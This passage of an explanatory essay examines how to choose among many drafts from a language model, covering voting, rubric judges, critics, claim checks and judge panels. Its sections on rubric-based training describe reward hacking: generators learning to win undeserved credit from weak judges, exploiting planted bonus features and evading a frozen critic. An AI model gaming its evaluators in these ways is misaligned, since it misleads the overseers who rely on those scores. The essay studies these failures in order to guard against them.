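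For mathematics, the program compares only the final answers and returns the most frequent one in the largest cluster. Ahmed and Elafifi tested both versions with three small generators, drawing up to 64 answers to each of 50 mathematics problems and 120 open-ended requests. They graded the mathematics answers against known answers and had GPT-4o mini score the open-ended ones from 1 to 10.

| Generator | Mathematics, single answer | Mathematics, cluster voting | Open-ended, single answer | Open-ended, cluster voting |
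|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 74% | 7.62 | 7.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 52% | 7.83 | 8.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% | 29% | 7.92 | 8.10 |

Voting added 10 to 29 percentage points in mathematics but at most 0.30 points on the ten-point scale for open-ended requests. The optimizer's curse probably inflates these figures, because the voting columns show the best result from six values of N. On a larger set of 200 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B gained 8.5 points at N = 32. On another 80 questions, which called for factual or reasoned answers of a few sentences, voting with the same model made no measurable difference at any N.

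Universal self-consistency, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no embedding model. It shows the generator all the drafts and has it pick the one that agrees best with the others, so the choice is based on agreement and not quality. In Ahmed and Elafifi's test with Qwen2.5-3B, the method raised scores on open-ended requests by 0.33 points with N = 8 drafts, but the gain was gone by N = 64. In mathematics it never helped, and at N = 16 it lowered the score by 12 percentage points. A small model may be bad at comparing dozens of texts at once.

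*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) measures similarity by counting the words and short phrases that two drafts share. It treats the drafts as a network with stronger links between more similar drafts. It splits the network where the links are weakest, keeps the larger part, and repeats this until no clean split remains. It then selects the draft with the strongest links to the rest. Counting words takes little compute, but it can give a low similarity score to two drafts that say the same thing in different words. Embeddings are better at matching such drafts.

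Choosing among 16 drafts from a Qwen model, ModeX raised accuracy in mathematics from 71% to 78%, while a reward model reached 82%. For news summaries, ModeX raised the average ROUGE-1 score from 33.0 to 34.3, while the reward model reached 33.5. But ModeX picks the summary that shares the most words with the other summaries, and ROUGE counts words shared with a reference summary, so ROUGE may favour ModeX. In the 2020 experiment, people disliked summaries that had been heavily selected for ROUGE, so a gain of 1.3 points is weak evidence that readers would notice an improvement.

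### Why the drafts are so alike

Ahmed and Elafifi attribute the small gains on open-ended requests to a lack of variety among the drafts. In a separate test with eight drafts per request, the largest cluster typically held 97% of the drafts from Qwen2.5-3B. For the question "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 drafts opened the same way and differed only in which considerations they listed. Choosing the most central draft without clustering gave nearly the same scores, because there was usually only one cluster.

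The cause seems to be instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before this training, the same model's largest cluster typically held only 38% of its drafts. That variety was of little use because the drafts were much worse. On a set of 40 requests, voting among the untuned model's drafts scored 6.20, while a single draft from the tuned model scored 7.75. Ahmed and Elafifi note that the untuned model's poor formatting may explain part of this gap.

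Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, didn't help either. A single draft scored 0.81 points lower at a temperature of 1.5 than at the usual 1.0, and voting recovered only 0.17 of those points.

Other sampling methods may do better. *XTC* (2026) describes one that excludes some of the generator's most likely next words. Crowd workers compared stories written with and without it for 100 prompts. They strongly preferred the XTC stories for creativity and usually rated them at least equal in quality. The workers compared single stories, so the result doesn't show that a vote or a judge can use the extra variety. Claims about such methods also need checking. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examines a human study of another method, min-p, and quotes many participants who preferred the stories from ordinary sampling.

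Ahmed and Elafifi conclude that when the drafts are nearly identical, no way of combining them can help. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this is too strong. Their generators were also small instruction-tuned models, yet a judge found answers worth 17 more points among 40 drafts. The tasks and measures differed, but one explanation fits both results. Two drafts about buying a horse can have nearly the same overall meaning although only one of them mentions vet bills. Their embeddings will be almost the same, but the draft that mentions vet bills might score higher on a rubric. Ahmed and Elafifi also warn that their measure can count drafts as the same when they share a template but differ in substance. Similarity between drafts therefore limits voting more than it limits a judge who knows which details matter.

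### Is the commonest answer the best one?

Voting works in mathematics because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. Choi and Li expect something similar in prose, where good drafts should resemble each other and errors should be outliers. This is plausible for facts. If one draft of a medical answer invents a drug interaction and 15 don't mention it, the draft most similar to the others will probably leave it out. But if the generator has learned a common misconception, the misconception will appear in most drafts and in the one selected.

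Law falls between mathematics and advice, because lawyers argue from competing considerations but legal exams can have fixed answers. Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, compared voting with best-of-N on five sets of multiple-choice questions. With up to 16 answers per question, reward models rarely beat the vote by much. The exception was an exam with 32 options per question, where a large reward model trained partly on legal data was right 10.2% more often than the vote, in relative terms, when the answers came from a 70-billion-parameter generator. When there are many options, votes are spread thinly and the most frequent answer is less reliable. Advice has no fixed list of options, so voting might do even worse there, but Romano and colleagues caution that their results may not extend beyond multiple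 choice.

There is good reason to doubt that the most typical draft of a story is the best. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their story pairs and found that the more popular story often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. A story chosen because it resembles 15 others is unlikely to have a twist that the others lack.

Drawing more drafts doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the advice is "go" in 40% of the drafts the generator would write for the woman, "stay" in 35% and "ask for a later start date" in 25%. With 16 drafts, any of the three could win the vote. With thousands, "go" would win almost every time, whether or not it was right for her. More drafts make the vote more likely to pick the generator's most common answer, but they don't help it find a rare draft that reflects a better understanding of her situation.

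Ahmed and Elafifi warn that where reasonable people differ, voting discards the minority view without any sign to the user. The woman could learn from a 40–35–25 split that her decision is a close one, but she would see only one draft, which advises her to go.

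## Can a rubric stand in for a test suite?

Unlike a vote among drafts, a rubric specifies which details matter, and it does so before anyone reads the drafts. Each criterion has a weight and describes one thing an answer should contain or avoid. A judge decides whether a draft meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score.

Suppose the woman's father has a sore knee and takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. She asks whether he can take ibuprofen. A short rubric for the answer might look like this, with the correct verdicts for two drafts.

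| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone on warfarin | 10 | true | true |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 5 | true | true |
| Lists at least three signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 4 | false (lists two) | true |
| Advises checking with a pharmacist or doctor | 3 | true | true |
| Uses plain language | 2 | true | true |
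| Recommends a similar drug, such as naproxen | −6 | false | false |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula for the score:

score = ( Σ w·g over positive weights + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative weights ) / Σ |w|,

where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the judge marks it true and 0 if not. Draft A earns 26 of the 30 points, including six for not recommending a similar drug, so it scores 0.87. Draft B scores 1.00 and wins.

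But suppose draft B also says that he can take 8 grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual adult maximum. No criterion mentions the dose, so the most dangerous sentence in either draft doesn't affect its score, and even a perfect judge would choose draft B. This is a rubric omission. A judge error would be crediting draft A with three signs of bleeding when it lists only two. A better judge would make fewer such errors, but fixing an omission requires a better rubric.

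### A criterion compared with a test

| | Test suite | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| One item | An input and the expected result | A sentence about what to include or avoid |
| Verdict on the item | A machine runs the program | A judge reads the draft |
| Marking the same draft twice | Normally gives the same verdict | May give a different verdict |
| Combining the items | The program must pass every test | Good marks can make up for bad ones |
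| Repairing a faulty item | An engineer corrects the test, and the verdict follows | An editor rewords the sentence, but the judge may still misapply it |

A rubric is easier to repair than a single overall score. If a judge says draft A lists three signs of bleeding, anyone can count them. If the rubric lacks a criterion about the dose, someone can add one, and it would apply to every later draft.

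A rubric is weaker than a test suite mainly because it adds up the scores for separate items. A program that fails one essential test fails outright, but a draft with a serious fault can make up the lost points by being clear and thorough. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) restore some of that strictness by dividing the criteria into hard rules, worth one point each, and principles, worth slightly less than one point in total. Satisfying every principle therefore can't make up for breaking a rule, although keeping another rule still can.

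Their judge can also write and run short programs to count words, look for forbidden terms or check arithmetic, so code can check part of the rubric. It ran a program in 59% of the judgments used as training data. For the ibuprofen question, code could count the signs in a list, but someone would still have to decide which of them are signs of bleeding.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) analyzes pairs of answers that rubric-based judging got wrong. It attributes 18 of them, or 43%, to matters of taste that no criterion could settle. In another 19, a suitable criterion existed but the judge couldn't apply it reliably. One of these required the answer to start with a verb, and another involved a chemistry calculation with planted errors. Better checking, such as running code, might have helped with some of these 19, but not with the 18 that depended on taste.

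*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that test suites and rubric judges can both accept bad work. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by up to 29%. Rubric judges also err mostly by accepting bad work. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 judges had balanced accuracies between 56% and 85% (guessing would give 50%). A rubric judge can make a new mistake on every draft, whereas a test suite's faults stay the same until someone edits it.

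### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues measured judge errors while training a generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a single judge used it to score the generator's answers. That score was the reward. In each subject, they trained the generator once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) was the reference judge. On the generator's answers from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

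Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, and weighted the counts by each criterion's importance.

| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
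| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in wrong credits in medicine. Results also differed between the judges on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The generator's score started at 0.214. It reached 0.293 with the weak judge and then fell to 0.277, while with the strong judge it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

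The panel can be wrong too. On older answers from GPT-4 models, the strong judge agreed with human experts about as well as the panel's members did. Some of the strong judge's wrong credits (15–28%) may therefore be the panel's mistakes, although this is less likely because a credit counted as wrong only if all three members rejected it. Each setting also had only one training run.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to explain and sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit, which fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here apply these groups to the ibuprofen rubric.

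- Partial fulfilment (36%): the criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some of them. The draft lists two signs of bleeding and the judge accepts them as three.
- Implied content (35%): the answer never makes the required statement, but the judge infers it. The draft says to avoid ibuprofen, and the judge credits it with explaining the risk of bleeding.
- Loose matching (29%): the answer says something related but different. The draft warns that ibuprofen can upset the stomach, and the judge counts this as a warning about bleeding.

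The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. More than a third of the errors involve criteria with several parts, so a rubric writer could try splitting those criteria up. Marking each criterion in a separate call might also help, but the evidence is mixed. It made verdicts more accurate in most of Zhang and colleagues' settings, yet in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical comparison it changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

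### What the rubric leaves out

A different failure occurred even with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original generator with the one trained on medical questions under that judge. When the panel's models used the rubric, they preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same models preferred the original generator's answers on 78.4%.

The 78.4% is hard to reproduce from the published counts, which leave out ties and give 82% by majority vote. Individually, the three judges preferred the original on 68% to 73% of questions. All of these figures show a preference for the original.

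On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained generator's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The answers had nearly tripled in length and contained more incorrect claims.

A likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. A rubric writer can easily list facts that belong in an answer about warfarin, but can't list every false or irrelevant sentence a model might add. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" would cover the paracetamol dose, but such criteria had only 3.6% of the weight, and the judge has to know the facts to apply them.

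However, the judges without the rubric were instructed to mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one, which may have strengthened their preference for the original generator. No people compared the two sets of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics' weights and the loss of quality as a correlation, because they didn't train with rebalanced rubrics.

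Some omissions may matter little. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with incomplete rubrics made results only gradually worse. The danger is greater when a rubric omits a whole kind of fault. Liu and Wang warn that this can happen when the rubric is written by comparing drafts, because the comparison can miss requirements that every draft violates. If all 16 drafts give the wrong dose, comparing them won't suggest a criterion about doses. Liu and Wang therefore write the criteria from the request alone.

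### What carries over to a fixed generator

These results all come from training, and the share of wrong credits rose because training taught the generator to write answers that earned them. Best-of-N doesn't train the generator, so the 65% and 75% figures don't apply. The error rates on answers from before training are more relevant. In medicine, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and the strong judge 4.8%. In science, the weak judge wrongly credited 19.8% and the strong judge 5.5%.

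Picking the highest-scoring draft favors drafts that the judge has overrated. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, every draft meets five, and the judge's errors are independent. If the judge wrongly credits 10% of all criteria, an average draft gets one undeserved credit, but the highest-scoring of 16 drafts gets 2.7 on average. If the judge wrongly credits 5%, the figures are 0.5 and 1.9. Undeserved credits can therefore put a draft ahead of one that meets one or two more criteria.

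Random errors can do more damage in selection than in training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. The trained model still got 72% of test questions right, compared with 76% after training on correct rewards, because the errors partly cancelled out over many questions. In selection, the judge chooses only once per question, so correct judgments on other questions can't make up for an error. If a judge that misjudged 40% of answers at random chose among 16 answers, half of them right, it would return a right answer only about 60% of the time.

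Rare tricks are more dangerous in training than in selection. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave answers a bonus for a known irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer itself. In six of eight settings, the generator began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. In the other two it never did, perhaps because it produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. A set of 16 drafts would seldom contain a feature that rare.

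How early a flaw is exploited in training is also a poor predictor of how much it harms selection. Models began exploiting a flaw sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. Favouring such a feature does less harm in selection, because it often means choosing a good answer. Favouring a feature that appears mostly in bad answers does more harm, if the generator produces it often enough for it to appear among the candidates.

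A rubric's omissions can cause trouble even when no model is trained on it. If most of the weight goes to what a draft contains, selection will favour the fuller drafts among the 16, whether or not their extra sentences are true. The effect should be smaller than in training, because selection can't produce a draft longer than any the generator wrote. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this, and the best-of-N gains that Zhang and colleagues found can't show it, because they were measured with the same rubric used for selection. A direct test would have judges who don't see the rubric compare single drafts with the winners at several values of N.

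There is some evidence that training a judge on rubric labels helps it pick successful answers, at least on tasks where success is measurable. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes a judge that chose among eight runs of an agent. A random choice succeeded 57.9% of the time. The judge's choices succeeded 63.6% of the time when its training data recorded only whether runs had succeeded, and 73.8% when rubric labels were added.

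### Holding back some of the criteria

The nearest published equivalent of hidden tests for rubrics is to vary the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, typically 30% or 50%. All answers to the same question were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. A weak judge provided the reward, and a stronger one measured the results with full rubrics on separate benchmarks.

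Without dropout, the stronger judge's score rose and then fell. In late training, dropout raised that score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so it mainly reduced the later decline. Removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none. Most conditions had a single training run.

Randomly dropping rubric criteria probably wouldn't help best-of-N selection. Yang and colleagues show that, on average, dropout scales every answer's advantage over the others by the same factor. It also adds noise, mostly to answers whose advantage comes from a single criterion, and they suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks during training. A fixed generator isn't learning, so dropout during selection would mostly discard information.

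A fixed split of the criteria would be closer to hidden tests. A developer could select drafts with half the criteria and score the winners with the other half. If the first score kept rising with N while the second fell, the selection would be rewarding mistakes. Similar criteria should stay in the same half, because a held-back copy of a criterion isn't an independent check. Yang and colleagues met the same problem in training. If two criteria express one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. They got better results by dropping similar criteria together.

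The generator shouldn't see the held-back criteria either. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the whole rubric in the original generator's instructions, the panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Those answers may well have been better, but once the generator has read the criteria, its score on them is weaker evidence of qualities the rubric doesn't cover.

Scoring the winning answer on held-back criteria can show whether its quality extends beyond the criteria used to select it. But each verdict, and the choice of criteria, still depends on a judge's opinion. No criterion in the ibuprofen rubric mentions the paracetamol dose, so neither half of the rubric would catch the error.

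### Looking for the most likely fault

Programmers also use adversarial tests, which they design to break a particular program. *RLAC* (2025) applies the idea to text. An answer meets all its requirements only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so a model called a critic names that likely fault. An outside check then shows whether the fault is real. In training, the critic earns a reward for finding a real fault, and the model that wrote the answer earns one when the critic fails to find any.

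The main experiment used short biographies, with Wikipedia as the source of truth. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%. A method that checked every fact reached 87% but needed 439,000 checks during training, compared with 77,000 for the method that reached 89%. Training on a reward model's scores reached only 72%.

The outside check was essential. In a test with a smaller generator, replacing the real verdicts with random ones lowered the share of correct facts from 62% to 61%. The critic also had to keep learning. When the researchers froze it, the generator soon evaded it, and about 81% of the facts the critic flagged were correct.

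*RLAC* tests the idea only in training, but it is attractive for best-of-N because a fixed generator can't learn to evade a frozen critic. The biographies contained about 34 facts each, so checking 16 drafts in full would take about 550 checks. If a critic named one doubtful fact per draft, only 16 checks would be needed. Some drafts would still pass with errors the critic had missed, and a larger N would produce more such drafts.

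The outside check covers only faults that the critic names and that a source or program can verify. In the ibuprofen example, a critic could flag the paracetamol dose even though the rubric omits it. But it is a matter of opinion whether the answer is frightening or reassuring enough for the father.

### Checking claims and citations

A more thorough method is to check every claim. A program splits the answer into short factual claims, looks each one up in a trusted source, and reports the share that the source supports. FactScore, which *RLAC* uses as its outside check, does this with Wikipedia. A language model usually still has to judge whether the source supports each claim, but that is a narrow question, and the model has the evidence in front of it.

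Selecting answers by their share of correct claims would favour short, cautious drafts, because an answer can raise that share by saying less. With the frozen critic, 82.5% of the smaller generator's facts were correct, compared with 81.7% when the critic kept learning, but its biographies contained fewer correct facts on average (17.8 compared with 21.6). Most rubrics favour full drafts, so using both could offset some of each bias. The rubric would penalise missing content, and the claim check would penalise false additions.

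Citations need two checks. A program can look up whether each cited work exists, and could easily do so for all 16 drafts. Someone then has to read the work to see whether it supports the claim. A real article about warfarin may not cover ibuprofen, and a judge that matches topics loosely could miss this, just as it does with rubric criteria.

Selection also can't supply citations that the generator doesn't write. In Yang and colleagues' science tests, the 8-billion-parameter generators met at most 0.5% of the citation criteria, with or without dropout. If one draft in 200 had a suitable citation, a set of 16 would contain such a draft only about 8% of the time.

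Checking an answer's claims and citations can settle its facts, but not how much weight someone deciding about a job should give her father's health.

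## Does a stronger judge, or a panel of judges, make selection safer?

The woman's 16 drafts still need a judge, because how to weigh her father's health against a job is a matter of opinion. A developer can improve the judging by having the judge score on a finer scale, score each draft repeatedly, compare drafts side by side or reason for longer, or by adding other judges. Most of the measured gains from these changes come from tasks with checkable answers.

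### Finer and repeated scores

A prompted judge usually scores each draft with a whole number, so two drafts often tie. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets a finer score from the same model by using the probability it assigns to each possible score before writing one. Suppose the model gives one draft a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another draft a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. Both would normally receive a 4, but weighting each score by its probability gives averages of 4.4 and 4.1.

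Kwok and colleagues also widen the scale to 20 levels, average several scorings, and ask about separate criteria. They tested this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks with automatic checks, by showing the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one successful and one failed run of the same task. Going from one score level to 20 raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and going from one scoring to 16 raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Using three criteria together gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one alone.

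For one pair of runs, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale scored the two runs equally in 88 of 100 attempts and preferred the right run in the other 12. With random tie-breaking, it would pick the right run about 56 times. The finer score never tied and picked the right run 77 times.

Scoring an answer repeatedly removes only the errors that change from one reading to the next. A judge that overrates warm prose will do so on all 16 readings. Kwok and colleagues argue that repetition helps less and less because some biases recur on hard examples.

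They then used the full method to choose among several runs.

| Tasks | Candidates | Average candidate | Selected candidate | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 from GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 each from three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The judge captured 38% of the possible gain on the first set and 25% on the second. On SWE-bench Verified, the best of the three models scored 76.8% alone, so selection scored only 1.4 points higher than always using that model. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated medical records, choosing among five runs raised success from 70.2% to 73.3%. All three sets have known outcomes, and pools of three to five answers are too small to show whether quality would fall in larger pools.

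### Comparing drafts side by side

For everyday requests, comparing answers directly seems to help more than scoring them one at a time. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well a judge chose among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the judge's apparent accuracy came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same one. Its choices captured only 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

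The judge's scores also tied in 67% of comparisons. In a separate best-of-2 test, showing the judge both answers together raised the share of the gain it captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. That is a large improvement, but the test used only two answers, the smallest possible N.

With more drafts, the system has to combine many comparisons. Kwok and colleagues first compare each draft with two others, then compare the leaders with all the other drafts. For 16 drafts and three leaders, this takes 58 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses a knockout tournament instead.

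1. The generator writes eight candidates, and the system pairs them off.
2. Five judges compare each pair, each on one aspect, such as logical soundness. They are copies of one model with different instructions.
3. Each judge sees the pair in both orders. If its two verdicts conflict, its vote goes to one of the candidates at random.
4. The candidate with more votes advances, and ties are broken at random. After seven matches, one candidate remains.

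Guan and Du compared this with other ways of choosing among eight candidates. The table shows their results for answers by GPT-5.2, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge. In the "separate approval" column, the judges consider the same aspects but approve or reject each candidate on its own.

| Task | Majority vote | Reward model | Separate approval | Tournament, five general votes | Tournament, five aspects |
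|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 66.0% | 68.0% | 78.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT mathematics | 26.9% | 30.1% | 36.6% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.0% | 11.7% | 12.7% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Chess moves, advantage in pawns | 1.87 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 1.52 | 1.98 |

The tournament by aspect was best in 14 of 15 generator-task combinations. But a tournament with five votes on the general question "which is better?" did worse than separate approval on every task in the table. Asking the same question five times probably repeats the same mistakes, while asking about different aspects can catch different ones.

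The method kept its lead in most settings with up to 16 candidates. Guan and Du did not test any writing tasks. Of the tasks they tested, chess is the closest to advice because a position can have several good moves, but a chess engine still scored the moves.

Their method also lets a user say what matters to her. The woman could add an aspect about her father's health and give it three votes, though she would have to choose that number herself. When Guan and Du added conciseness with three votes, the chosen AIME solutions became 13% to 16% shorter, and accuracy in mathematics fell by at most three problems in any setting.

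When judges compare two answers side by side, the order of the answers can change the verdict. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four open-weight model families reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Checking both orders is therefore essential with such judges. Choosing also gets harder as the number of answers grows. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of research agents were less accurate at finding a verified run among four to seven faulty alternatives than at comparing it with one. Some decline is inevitable, since each added alternative is another chance for a mistake.

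### Longer reasoning

A judge can also use more compute to reason before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to reproduce the scores of a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. When an 8-billion-parameter judge reasoned for an average of 43 tokens (words or parts of words), its agreement with the reference was 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.86 with 200 tokens and 0.89 with 982.

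Liu and colleagues tested judges that reason before choosing in training but not in best-of-N, and a judge can agree with another model yet disagree with readers. In Fein and colleagues' test on stories, the judge that reasoned first agreed with readers less often than reward models that didn't. Longer reasoning may still help a judge check a draft's arithmetic or consistency, but these results don't show that it helps a judge choose among prose drafts.

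### What a panel removes

Averaging several judges' scores cancels errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. Suppose a draft deserves a 6 and three judges err by +2, −1 and −1. Their average is 6. If all three also add two points for a warm tone, the average is 8, and 300 judges with the same bias would still overrate the draft by two points.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general formula. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

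σ² × (1/J + ρ(J−1)/J).

As J grows, the first term approaches 0 and the second approaches ρ. The table shows how this affects choosing the best of 16 drafts, assuming that quality and each judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that errors are unrelated to quality.

| Panel | Variance of average error | Gain in true quality | Overstatement by the winning score |
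|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Five judges, independent errors | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| Five judges, correlation of 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation of 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 0.72 |

When judges' errors are correlated, the first five judges bring most of the possible improvement. Half of each judge's error variance is shared, but with five judges the shared error, which the panel can't detect, accounts for 83% of the winner's overstatement.

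Every panel helps under these assumptions. But if the errors the judges share are heavy-tailed or largest on bad drafts, the quality of the chosen draft can still fall as N grows, and adding judges with the same errors won't prevent it.

If the judges' errors don't have heavy tails, Afrin and Shihab prove that the selected draft is on average at most 2√(2v·log N) worse than the best draft in the pool, where N is the number of drafts and v measures the spread of the panel's average error. Going from 16 to 64 drafts raises this limit by 22%. Using a panel lowers v, but it can't remove the errors that the judges share. Even a low limit doesn't guarantee that the selected draft is better than a single draft generated without selection, because the limit only measures the gap from the best draft.

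Two early studies of panels, or ensembles, of reward models date from 2023: Coste and colleagues' *Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization* and Eisenstein and colleagues' *Helping or herding?* As Afrin and Shihab summarise this work, ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, especially when their members already differed before they learned from preferences. But *Helping or herding?* found that every member overrated some of the same bad answers. Some ensembles used the lowest score instead of the average, which catches a draft that only some members overrate, but not one that they all overrate.

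### How much judges have in common

Language models share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of answers with a trusted label marking the better one. Their main panel of ten judges used five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the panel carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. By the formula behind that estimate, a panel with the same average correlation would carry less information than five independent judges, however many judges it had.

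The next table compares three panels on the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

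The second panel was the most accurate, although its errors were the most alike. Voting added only about one point to its members' average accuracy. All three members made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for frontier models from different companies and 0.40 for Gemini models.

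On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the mixed panel's vote was the most accurate, at 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the panel of three frontier models. A developer can't assume that either panel will always be better, so they need some trusted labels to choose between them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found even more overlap in judges' errors. Its nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one unanimous mistake. Neither experiment used best-of-N, but unanimous mistakes would let a bad draft win a panel's vote.

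### Shared tastes

Judges may also share preferences, such as for text by related models. Awuni and colleagues compared how judges from different model families rated the same family's answers, so that differences in quality wouldn't look like favouritism. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel's members altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a panel balanced between families.

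This bias matters less when all the drafts come from one generator than when the pool is mixed, because a bonus that every draft receives can't change the winner. Kwok and colleagues used a mixed pool on SWE-bench Verified, where a Gemini model chose among runs by Claude, Gemini and MiniMax models.

A preference for predictable writing would be more worrying, because it could make every judge on a panel choose the blandest of 16 drafts. Training a model to be an assistant makes its writing more predictable, and might also make it prefer predictable writing when it judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training. As measured by an outside model, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the untrained model's. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%.

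When the models judged which of two stories was better, the estimated growth in their preference for the more predictable one was always under one percentage point. The data can't rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The study covers only small models and ten story prompts, so larger judges might behave differently.

Training changed other habits more. When asked to pick the better story, OLMo-2 judges favoured short stories more strongly after training, and Zephyr judges favoured long ones more strongly. A panel with both might cancel some of that error.

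When asked which story was more creative, all five trained judges failed a basic check in which they had to prefer a story to the same words in random order. One chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. All five passed when asked which story was better. A panel wouldn't have cancelled the failure on creativity, so a developer who put the word "creative" in every judge's instructions could make the whole panel unreliable. The judges were also poor at noticing stories written for a different prompt, with accuracies of only 50% to 70%.

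### Why agreement is weak evidence

If every judge scores warm drafts two points higher than plain ones, the warm drafts may really be two points better, or every judge may overrate warmth by two points. The scores would be the same either way, so nobody can tell from them which is true. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any error that all the judges share. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors that differ from judge to judge, and averaging reduces only those same errors.

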